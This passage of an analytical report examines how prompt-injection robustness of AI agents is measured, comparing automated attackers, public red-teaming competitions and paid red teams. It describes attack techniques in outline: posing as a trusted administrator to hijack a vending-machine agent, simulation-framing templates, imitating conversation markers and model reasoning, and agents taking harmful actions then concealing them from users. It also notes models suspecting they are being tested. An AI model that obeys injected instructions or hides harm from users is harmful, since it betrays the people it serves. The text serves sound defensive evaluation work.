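Even with these reservations, the result gives reason to distrust a modest human test that finds no attacks. The same applies to tests with weaker automated attackers. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and had each try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A tester with only GPT-5.5 could have mistaken some of the harder scenarios for safe ones.

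### The vending machine

GPT-Red has also attacked a system in real use. Andon Labs built an AI agent called Vendy to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, sets prices and orders goods. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulated copy to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

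GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. Its message contained invented details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

A test on one vending machine can't establish a failure rate, and the attack was closer to direct injection, since the attacker wrote to the agent as a customer would. The practice runs matter more, because GPT-Red made its failed attempts on the copy, where the machine's owner could not have seen them. Anthropic's point that repeated attempts expose a real attacker to detection therefore doesn't hold here. An outsider would first have to build a good enough copy, which is hard for a private company's system but easier for an assistant anyone can subscribe to.

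### When the examiner has also been the trainer

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. This reverses the order in the paper by Nasr's group, where the attacker works against a finished defence. GPT-Red could still revise its text during a test, but it had never been trained against GPT-5.6. Sol's failure rate of 0.05% on direct injections therefore shows how well it resists a familiar attacker that was not trained to beat it.

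GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, so it was a working attacker, and the improvement in GPT-5.6 is real. But GPT-5.5 had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and the next attacker still broke it. OpenAI also found that attackers trained against a defender that doesn't learn became stronger mainly against that defender. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would therefore probably do better than GPT-Red did. Researchers testing activation consistency training used this approach on small models, training a new attack model against each version of the target.

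OpenAI took some precautions against testing GPT-5.6 on what it had already seen. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one set of tasks in each area, such as web search, and left injections in agentic coding tasks out of the training. GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and nearly half of the cases in these reserved tests, depending on the test. Some of those failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases, and OpenAI had picked many of the attacks for their strength. But these failure rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.05%, and they are the better guide to how the model handles strong attacks it hasn't trained on.

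OpenAI says GPT-Red has also had less training on images and on attacks that develop over several messages. In its indirect attacks, GPT-Red controls a single tool result or a small set of files, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who sends the woman with the mailbox two emails that work together.

### Why Sol has such different scores

Anthropic reports that attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts and 3.1% of the time on a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is about 60 times OpenAI's figure of 0.05%.

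The 0.05% is for direct injections, such as attempts to make the model reveal a secret PIN, and the 3.1% is for indirect ones. OpenAI also averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, so a scenario in which only the last of many attempts succeeded would hardly change the average. Gray Swan's set, by contrast, includes only attacks that had worked on several models.

OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks are much closer to Gray Swan's. On the replica of the competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and TechRepublic cited an average of 3.77% from OpenAI's documentation. The tests differ in other ways, so the agreement may be partly luck. But most of the apparent contradiction between the two companies seems to come from comparing direct attacks with indirect ones.

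Even among direct injections, the model's failure rate depends on the type of attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9% of the attacks that imitate its reasoning. That 4.1% failure rate is about 80 times the overall rate.

OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the original competition against GPT-5.6. None succeeded, and the one recorded success was a grading error. Someone reporting only that test could have said that no attacks worked, although a stronger attacker in the same kind of scenario apparently still succeeded occasionally. The name "GPT-5.6" also covers several models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 30.4% for the Terra variant and 43.9% for Luna.

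### Anthropic's tests in three settings

Anthropic relies on outside attackers for its adaptive tests. In coding and computer-use tasks, the attacker is Gray Swan's tool Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers, and makes 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and each scenario had ten attempts. The table gives the results from the Opus 5 system card with written reasoning turned on. "Probes" are classifiers that check what the model is about to read for injected instructions, and auto mode adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

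| Setting | Added safeguards | Opus 4.8, attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | None | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
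| Browser | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, but the columns for attempts and scenarios give quite different impressions. In coding without safeguards, only about 45 of 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but those successes were spread over a third of the scenarios.

For the coding test, Gray Swan tuned Shade against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios it then used to test the new ones. This training prepared Shade for the tasks, an advantage no real attacker would have, but not for the weaknesses of Opus 5.

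The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, suggest that such an attacker can become outdated. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency hub that Shade, again trained on earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded in either setting, compared with 58% in coding and 19% in computer use against the older Haiku 4.5. But on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attackers broke Haiku 5.5 in computer use within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time. If each attempt had a one-in-1,000 chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only 1.5% of the time.

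The two tests use different scenarios, and some of the benchmark's may be harder for the model. Still, an adaptive attacker should do better than a fixed list of attacks, and here it apparently did much worse. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's newer models have learned to resist the kinds of attack that Shade developed against the older ones. Shade would need to be trained again, against Haiku 5.5, before its failures there could be strong evidence that the model resists prompt injection.

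In February 2026, VentureBeat reported zero successful attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. That result did not last either. Five months later, Shade broke the newer Opus 4.8 in more than half of the coding scenarios. The test had probably become harder, though Opus 4.8 may have been weaker than its predecessor.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, which succeeded Opus 5 in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test, and that the attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark fell to 1.0% within 15 attempts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.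 A model that suspects a test might be warier of strange instructions than it would be when handling someone's real email, although the article gives no evidence that this has affected injection results.

### Where the zero in the browser came from

Anthropic found no successful browser attacks on Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with auto mode on, the same result as for Opus 5. Without safeguards, and with reasoning on, the success rates against these three models ranged from 0.93% for Sonnet 5 to 29.7% for Mythos 5. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut successes from roughly 400 in 1,290 attempts to one. Since models with such different resistance all ended up at or near zero, the safeguards must provide most of the protection. The Decoder pointed out that Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 when neither had safeguards.

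Anthropic's earlier browser test shows a similar pattern. The attack success rates against four models ranged from 8.0% to 13.8% without safeguards and from 1.4% to 2.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Its previous safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

So it matters a great deal whether the professionals tried to get past auto mode. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't make clear whether each scenario involved ten different texts or ten runs of the same one. It also doesn't mention any attempt to rework the attacks after auto mode blocked them.

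The attacks may have been written to fool only the model. They fooled Opus 4.8 almost a third of the time, but failed nearly every time once auto mode's classifier was added. Nasr's group saw something similar with fixed attacks, which never got past some detectors that a search for new attacks later beat in most scenarios. But the results could also mean that auto mode is very good at blocking attacks. It checks actions as well as text, so it may be harder to evade than those detectors were. To tell the two explanations apart, Anthropic would have to let the red-teamers see what auto mode blocked and give them time to work around it.

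Neither 3.70% nor zero applies to Claude Cowork users who have auto mode off. Cowork still runs with probes for them, and Anthropic didn't include probes without auto mode in the browser test. The company also doesn't report how often Opus 5 completed the user's task in this test, so readers can't tell whether auto mode reached zero while also stopping many legitimate actions.

### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

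Training on an attack model's output works only if the attacks differ in ways that matter. In the experiment that Help Net Security described, from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. Two trained attack models, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith's attacks succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33.39%, so PISmith's collection was much larger (7,132 working attacks to 4,282).

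The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection. They tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with one fixed attack and two adaptive ones, which had about 250 tries per task. For each model, they reported the most successful attack. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method in which the model imitates recorded examples of good behaviour.

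| Model | Training method | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but this is weak evidence that larger collections are generally worse. If the two collections were equally good and the tasks independent, a gap as wide as 19 to 11 would appear about one time in ten. In the experiments with Llama, the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so the results reveal little about the effect of size. Help Net Security also notes that the 40 tasks were known weak spots of the unprotected Qwen model.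 And the version of Qwen that resisted better in the first row completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53 of 97 compared with 59, so some of its resistance may have come from doing less. The experiment does show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence.

He and colleagues suspect that the attack models repeated themselves. An attack model is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, such as convincing the agent that the user's task is already finished, training encourages it to use the same trick on the next task. Both tools include a measure meant to encourage variety, but the measures are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Before OpenAI built GPT-Red, it had noticed that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones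 that didn't work.

To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. They measured how well the techniques collected so far could explain a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tools had kept finding new techniques, this score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages. This supports the idea that the later attacks added little, but it is a weaker explanation for why PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's, since the scores of both had stopped improving.

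PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attack model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique the list doesn't yet cover. Its scores rose to about 0.60 and 0.77. A rise was expected because the same kind of score had guided its training, but the researchers measured it on attacks the system had not seen.

Repetition also weakens a test, because attempts that share a technique tend to fail together, but testers do not yet commonly report how many techniques they used. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, notes that Google rewards new manipulation techniques when it tests Gemini 4 but publishes neither a list of them nor figures on how much they cover. OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-Red's attacks are varied mainly on its researchers' reading of the attacks and on the trial with nine defenders. That trial is evidence that GPT-Red does not rely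 on a single technique that works on everything, but it does not show how many techniques GPT-Red can use.

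## Public red-teaming competitions

A crowd of people with different habits may find more kinds of attack than an attack model, which tends to reuse whatever has worked for it. In a public red-teaming competition, hundreds or thousands of participants attack the same models for prizes. HackAPrompt, an early example, was held in 2023, when attackers mostly typed their injections straight into a chatbot. Later competitions have targeted agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* considers these competitions particularly useful for testing models that have learned to resist known attacks, because participants keep looking for new ones.

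### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan held the first round of its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts in three weeks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios involved agents with tools such as email or smart-home controls, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

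Participants chose a scenario and one of the models, whose names the organizers hid. They could read the operator's instructions, the user's request and the material the agent was about to process, which had a gap for their own text. In one scenario, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant first read the existing reviews, and the participant controlled part of one. To succeed, the participant had to make the assistant post a one-star review but have it tell the user that it had posted five stars.

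In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did the harm and hid it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then graded the agent's visible reply on up to three criteria, such as whether it mentioned anything suspicious. The organizers removed the attacker's text from what the grading model read, which made it harder for an attack to fool both the agent and the grader.

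Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts, including at least once against every model. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. The organizers excluded four pilot scenarios from the final results. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

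### Twenty-four scenarios without a success

No attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in the other 24 scenarios, though some succeeded elsewhere in the same competition. Anyone who had tested only those 24 would have reported that no attack worked.

A test of 200 attempts spread across all the scenarios could easily have missed the problem. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, all 200 would fail 37% of the time, and a tester would need about 600 attempts to reduce that to 5%. A tester who made all 200 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario would probably do worse, because the successes were concentrated in 13 scenarios. About two times in three, the tester would pick a scenario that nobody broke.

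Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 324 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, all 324 would still fail about 20% of the time. Participants also chose which scenarios to focus on, so some of the 24 may have received far fewer attempts than the average.

Because of the concealment rule, the success rate understates how often models take the harmful action. When an attack got Opus 4.5 to take that action, the agent's reply also met the concealment rule only about 24% of the time. A success rate of 0.5% therefore implies that the model took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, or roughly 250 times, rather than the 60 counted as successes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding figure is about 16%. In some of the 24 scenarios, Opus 4.5 may have done what the attacker wanted and then told the user about it. In the mailbox example, the woman's tax documents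 would already be gone by the time she was told.

Dziemian defends the rule by arguing that users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see. That is a good reason to measure concealment, and hidden attacks can also do damage for longer. But someone who wants to know whether a model can be prompt-injected should look at the rate of all harmful actions, which for the best model in the competition is about four times the rate under the rule.

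Chance affected the count too. The organizers ran each submitted attack once, and later reran a selection of the successful ones on the models they had broken. Many failed the second time. On Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent, the attacks worked again in half of the reruns or somewhat more. So the roughly 264,000 failed attempts probably include some that would have worked on another try.

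The result also bears on Anthropic's computer-use test, in which Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.71% of attempts with extended thinking off and never with it on. In the competition's computer-use scenarios, 1.1% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the organizers had disabled extended reasoning by default. The competition therefore roughly confirmed Shade's result without extended thinking but did not test the 0% result with it.

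### Successes kept coming

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian writes that there was "no sign of a plateau". If participants had been using up a small stock of working attacks, the curves would have flattened towards the end.

Between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, attacks succeeded at an increasing rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B, and SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained to ignore injections. The organizers think participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. A tester who stopped at 4,000 attempts and projected the rate forward would have underestimated the number of later successes.

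This is consistent with the flattening curves from Gray Swan's earlier benchmark. The benchmark counts each target only once, so its curves have to flatten as the vulnerable targets run out, whereas the competition's curves count every success, including those against scenarios that someone else had already broken.

For the same reason, a straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. If fifty people broke the same scenario with the same idea, the total would keep rising even though nobody had found anything new. The competition also ran in waves, and new scenarios would have added more easy targets. The curves show that participants could still break the models at the end of the three weeks. To find out whether they were still discovering weaknesses, one would have to count newly broken scenarios per thousand attempts.

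### A handful of skilled participants

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414, so the competition was closer to a test by 50 committed attackers than to one by 464.

The most general attacks came from even fewer people. The organizers searched the successful attacks for groups of near-copies that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant from a template that presents the agent's task as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also came from one participant each.

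If Gray Swan had invited only 50 people, chosen at random from the 464, there is a 63% chance that none of the four would have been among them. Other participants might have had similar ideas, and nine of them contributed to the fifth group. Still, a small panel's test can end without a successful attack because the right person wasn't there, and the organizer can't tell that from the results.

Participants also tried some approaches much more than others. The organizers had language models sort the attempts into 27 strategies, assigning about four to each attempt. More than 138,000 attempts gave the agent a plausible reason for the harmful action, while only about 1,550, just over half a percent of the total, relied on switching languages. Those multilingual attempts had a low success rate of 1.9%, but because there were so few, the competition provides much better evidence about persuasion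 in English than about attacks in other languages.

The strategies' average success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%. The most successful strategy was to imitate the agent's reasoning, the kind of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found. Since the people who use a strategy differ in skill and often combine several strategies, a tester can't tell from these averages which one would work best for an expert.

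### Attacks on the strongest model work on the others

After the competition, the organizers collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models. They took at most nine attacks for each pair of model and scenario, so that attacks on the weakest models would not fill the collection. Only 44 of the attacks had originally broken Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

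Attacks rarely worked in the opposite direction, from other models to Opus 4.5. Of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, at most one worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or xAI's Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 between 1% and 5% of the time. Only attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same model family, worked more than 10% of the time. CAISI also notes this one-way pattern.

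Testing a new model with attacks that worked on a weaker one can make the new model look safer than it is. If all 276 of the Qwen attacks failed against Opus 4.5, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their success rate at 1.1%, and a developer could truthfully say that the model had resisted hundreds of proven attacks. Yet in the same competition, people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke it in more than a third of the scenarios.

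The organizers suggest that an attack must exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past a well-defended model, and that other models share this weakness. Another possible explanation is that the 13 scenarios in which Opus 4.5 was beaten, which produced all 44 attacks, are easy ones where attacks would do well on any model. Comparing the 44 only with other attacks from the same scenarios would help distinguish the two explanations. The sample is also small, and the participants who broke Opus 4.5 were probably more skilled than average.

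The organizers also tried the collection on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian calls this a major improvement in robustness, and on these attacks it was. But participants had spent three weeks adapting their attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other 12 models, not to Gemini 3 Pro.

### Easier or harder than a real attack

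The participants had advantages over a stranger who sends an email. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try again after each failure. The organizers also asked AI companies to switch off any classifiers that normally protect their models. The 0.5% therefore applies to Opus 4.5 itself, not to products built on it.

For these reasons, the organizers describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants, and GPT-Red did far better than human attackers in OpenAI's copy of the competition.

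Dziemian argues that a 0.5% attack success rate is still a serious problem because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to hostile inputs, and most inputs are harmless. At that rate, an agent that reads 5,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, would be hijacked about once every 200 days. If an attacker can send it 100 hostile emails a day, it would be hijacked about once every two days.

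Other parts of the design made attacks harder than they might be in practice. Participants had one chance per conversation, so they could not plant one text to prepare the agent for another. The organizers say multi-step attacks have had some success elsewhere. The models were also anonymous, so participants could not easily use what they knew about a particular product, whereas a real attacker usually knows or can guess which assistant the victim uses. Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning did slightly worse than some others when the organizers tried them on other models, possibly because each model formats its reasoning differently.

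The lack of extended reasoning could have raised or lowered the success rate. In the rerun of the collected attacks, 30% worked on the reasoning version of the open model Kimi K2 and 35% on the ordinary version. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on (1.47%, compared with 1.61% with it off), but more often against OpenAI's o3-mini when it was set to reason at greater length (4.75%, compared with 4.23%). These differences are small, and participants may have attacked the versions in different ways.

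The realism of the scenarios may matter more. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents and 2.51% of attempts on coding agents. The coding scenarios came from records of real coding sessions, while language models simulated parts of the other settings. The organizers suggest that the real sessions looked more like the data companies use for safety training. If so, an agent could be well protected in settings that resemble its training data but much less so in an unusual office system, where a developer would be less likely to test it.

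### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

The earlier competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* analyses attacks from it, and the benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5 also came from it. Gray Swan ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, which paid for part of it and reviewed participants' appeals when the automatic judge rejected an attack (Gray Swan, 2025).

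| | Agent Red Teaming, spring 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | About 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Harmful goals or scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Kinds of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Concealment required | Not as a general rule | In most scenarios |
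| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

In the 2025 challenge, participants broke every model many times for every one of the 44 goals, whereas Opus 4.5 had 24 unbroken scenarios in the later competition. The best models probably did become somewhat more secure in the roughly eight months between the two. But in the first competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning faced about 110,000 attempts, or 2,500 per goal, almost eight times as many as Opus 4.5 faced per scenario. Participants could also use direct attacks and generally did not have to hide the harm from a user. With 2,500 attempts per scenario, participants in the later competition might have broken several of the 24.

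The leaderboard shows that the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of what a determined expert can do. Gray Swan counted each combination of model and goal that a participant broke only once. The top five participants all finished with 924, which suggests that this was the maximum. (With 22 models and 44 goals there would be 968 combinations, but two models joined late, which may explain the difference.) If so, each of the five broke every model on every goal available to them, including the model on which fewer than 1.5% of all attempts succeeded.

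Published success rates for this challenge vary because writers use different denominators. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average of 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. These can't be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, since the 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of that total. They may be shares of a smaller group, such as the attacks that participants formally submitted. The indirect and direct rates can still be compared if they use the same denominator, and the higher rate for indirect attacks agrees with OpenAI's later finding that they are harder to resist.

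Here too, some attacks worked on other models. In his talk on the state of agent security, Zou put the share at between 15% and 50%.

### What the prizes reward

Half of the prize money in the 2025 challenge, $86,000, went to the participants with the most successes. Under the rules on Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* page, repeating a success against the same model and goal earned no extra points. Participants who wanted to win had good reason to find one template that worked widely and apply it everywhere as fast as possible, especially since speed decided ties. They had little reason to spend a week on the most resistant combination of model and goal.

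The rule also gave participants no reason to attack an easy target again once they had broken it, so more of their later attempts went to hard targets. The success rate was probably lower than it would have been if they had spread their attempts evenly.

Gray Swan partly corrected for this by offering separate prizes to the first person to break a particular combination, which made unbroken targets more attractive. An organizer could go further by publishing a list of the unbroken scenarios and offering most of the prize money for breaking them. If skilled attackers then spent weeks on those scenarios without success, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness than an unbroken scenario that most participants may have skipped.

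The prizes are small for the work involved, averaging about $4.60 per successful attack in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and $2.80 in the earlier challenge. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, who began for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year. Many people who like puzzles will work for that, and the results show that some of them are very good. But somebody with a reliable attack on a widely used assistant could probably earn more by selling or using it, so participants may keep their best discoveries to themselves.

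Gray Swan has its own commercial interest. Forbes reports that it uses data from its competitions to train Shade and Cygnal, a product that monitors customers' AI systems. Dziemian's account of the results ends by offering a sales demonstration. This interest is a reason to read the company's conclusions carefully, but not to doubt that the models failed, because the UK and US government institutes received the full data.

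### Microsoft's email challenge

Neither Gray Swan competition tested how well add-on defences work, because the Arena's organizers wanted them turned off and the 2025 challenge focused on the agents. Microsoft did test them in its LLMail-Inject competition and announced the winners in March 2025. Participants wrote emails meant to hijack a simulated email assistant, which is almost exactly the situation of the woman with the mailbox. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) called the competition a realistic adaptive challenge, and they turned the attacks into a public dataset.

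Participants in the LLMail-Inject challenge also knew about the defences they faced. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), the third-prize winner, Tsun-Han Chiang, says he learned a lot from reading about the defences and analysing the results of his attacks. By contrast, participants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran did not know whether a defence was active.

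Microsoft's account of one winning approach shows how knowing why an email failed helps an attacker. The attackers first imitated the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, so that their text would seem to come from someone else. They expected one of the defences, a language model that judged the emails, to notice these markers, so they tried web-page code, which is full of similar symbols, as camouflage. They also experimented with other languages, added random characters and deleted parts of the text. An attacker who saw only that an email had failed would not have known what to change, because either the assistant could have ignored it or a defence could have caught it.

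A null result under these conditions would be more convincing than one from the Arena, at least for a claim about a product with its defences on. Participants had the information that security researchers assume a serious attacker will have. However, Microsoft ran the challenge partly to teach people about indirect injection in a safe environment, and a competition that attracts beginners needs many more attempts before we can conclude anything about experts. Chiang was not a beginner, since his job involved training language models. He and other participants also co-wrote the paper.

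### Later rounds in 2026

Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a new three-week contest, IPI Black, whose participants attack "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds a model in a real product. The first round tested models without the protection of this software. Reflection calls IPI Black the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but the company is one of the sponsors. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes on 20 October, which may be the same contest.

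Attacks from human competitors hardly worked on Gemini 4 Argon, but Google DeepMind's team of sixteen AI agents later broke it in many scenarios. If human competitors fail to break a model, that is therefore weaker evidence that it can't be prompt-injected than it was in 2025, at least if their attacks were written for earlier models.

Low success rates in later rounds can also mislead. After each round, AI companies receive the attacks that worked on their own models and on open-weight ones, and can train new models to resist them. Many of the same participants may then return with the same favourite techniques. A low success rate could mean that the new model is secure, or only that the participants haven't yet changed their methods enough.

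The organizers could distinguish these cases by including an old model under a hidden name in every round. If participants still broke Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios but never broke its successor, the successor's result could not be due to a lack of effort or skill. Participants could still have failed because their techniques were outdated, unless most of the attacks that worked on the old model had not appeared in earlier rounds.

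## Hired red teams and bug bounties

Companies can also hire people to attack their systems, or promise to pay anyone who finds a weakness. Hired testers have to put in the time whether or not they succeed. The company can explain to them how the system works internally and ask them to keep trying after they fail. A bug bounty pays only for findings. Nobody has to look, and people who find nothing have no reason to write in. If a bounty brings no reports, the company can't tell whether many experts failed or nobody tried, unless it can measure the effort.

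### 127 paid workers against three systems

OpenAI researchers paid attackers both wages and bounties in one test. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model to put its operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text from tools. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way and had 127 remote workers in the United States attack it. The workers also attacked the original model and a third system that paired the trained model with an output monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the same model that checked whether each answer broke any instructions, and an attack counted as a failure if the monitor caught it.

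There were 19 kinds of task. In one, the operator tells the model to keep a PIN secret and the worker tries to get it. In another, the model must never use a certain word. These are direct injections, typed by the worker to the model, so the results are weak evidence about injections that arrive in a user's email.

Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a kind of task. Workers received base pay and could also earn bonuses. For each combination, the researchers put $30 per assigned worker into a pot, which was shared by the workers who broke that combination. Most pots held $510, for 17 workers. A worker who was the only one to break a combination got the whole pot, so workers had a reason to persist with the hard ones and to keep their methods to themselves.

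| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the worker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Hardened model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Hardened model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The workers made more than 1.5 times as many attempts on the hardened model as on the original and still succeeded a third as often, so its better result can't be explained by workers giving up sooner. The benefit of the monitor is less certain. Workers tried less hard against it, and if the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 11.7% and 7.1% about 7% of the time.

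Each system had only 19 kinds of task, so each of the 268 tasks in the last row must be one worker's attack on one kind of task. The 7.1% is therefore a single worker's success rate, not the group's. If each of 17 workers independently had a 7.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 71% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since some tasks are harder for everybody, but a company that hired one person per task would have missed most of what the group found.

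The table covers 804 tasks, although 127 people with ten tasks each would make 1,270. If workers abandoned the missing tasks, the real success rates were lower. The workers also weren't security specialists. About half had a bachelor's degree, and the others' education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD.

The same hardened model scored a perfect 1.00 on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, a fixed set of attacks that includes attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. The original GPT-5 Mini scored 0.44. The workers attacked the model on different tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a reader who had seen only the perfect score would not have expected people without special training to break the model's instructions in more than one task in ten.

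### Professional attackers at Anthropic

In the "External Red Teaming" section of the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports how the model did against two fixed sets of attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its public competitions. The section doesn't describe hired testers, their working hours or their level of access, because nobody in that test was attacking Sonnet 5 itself.

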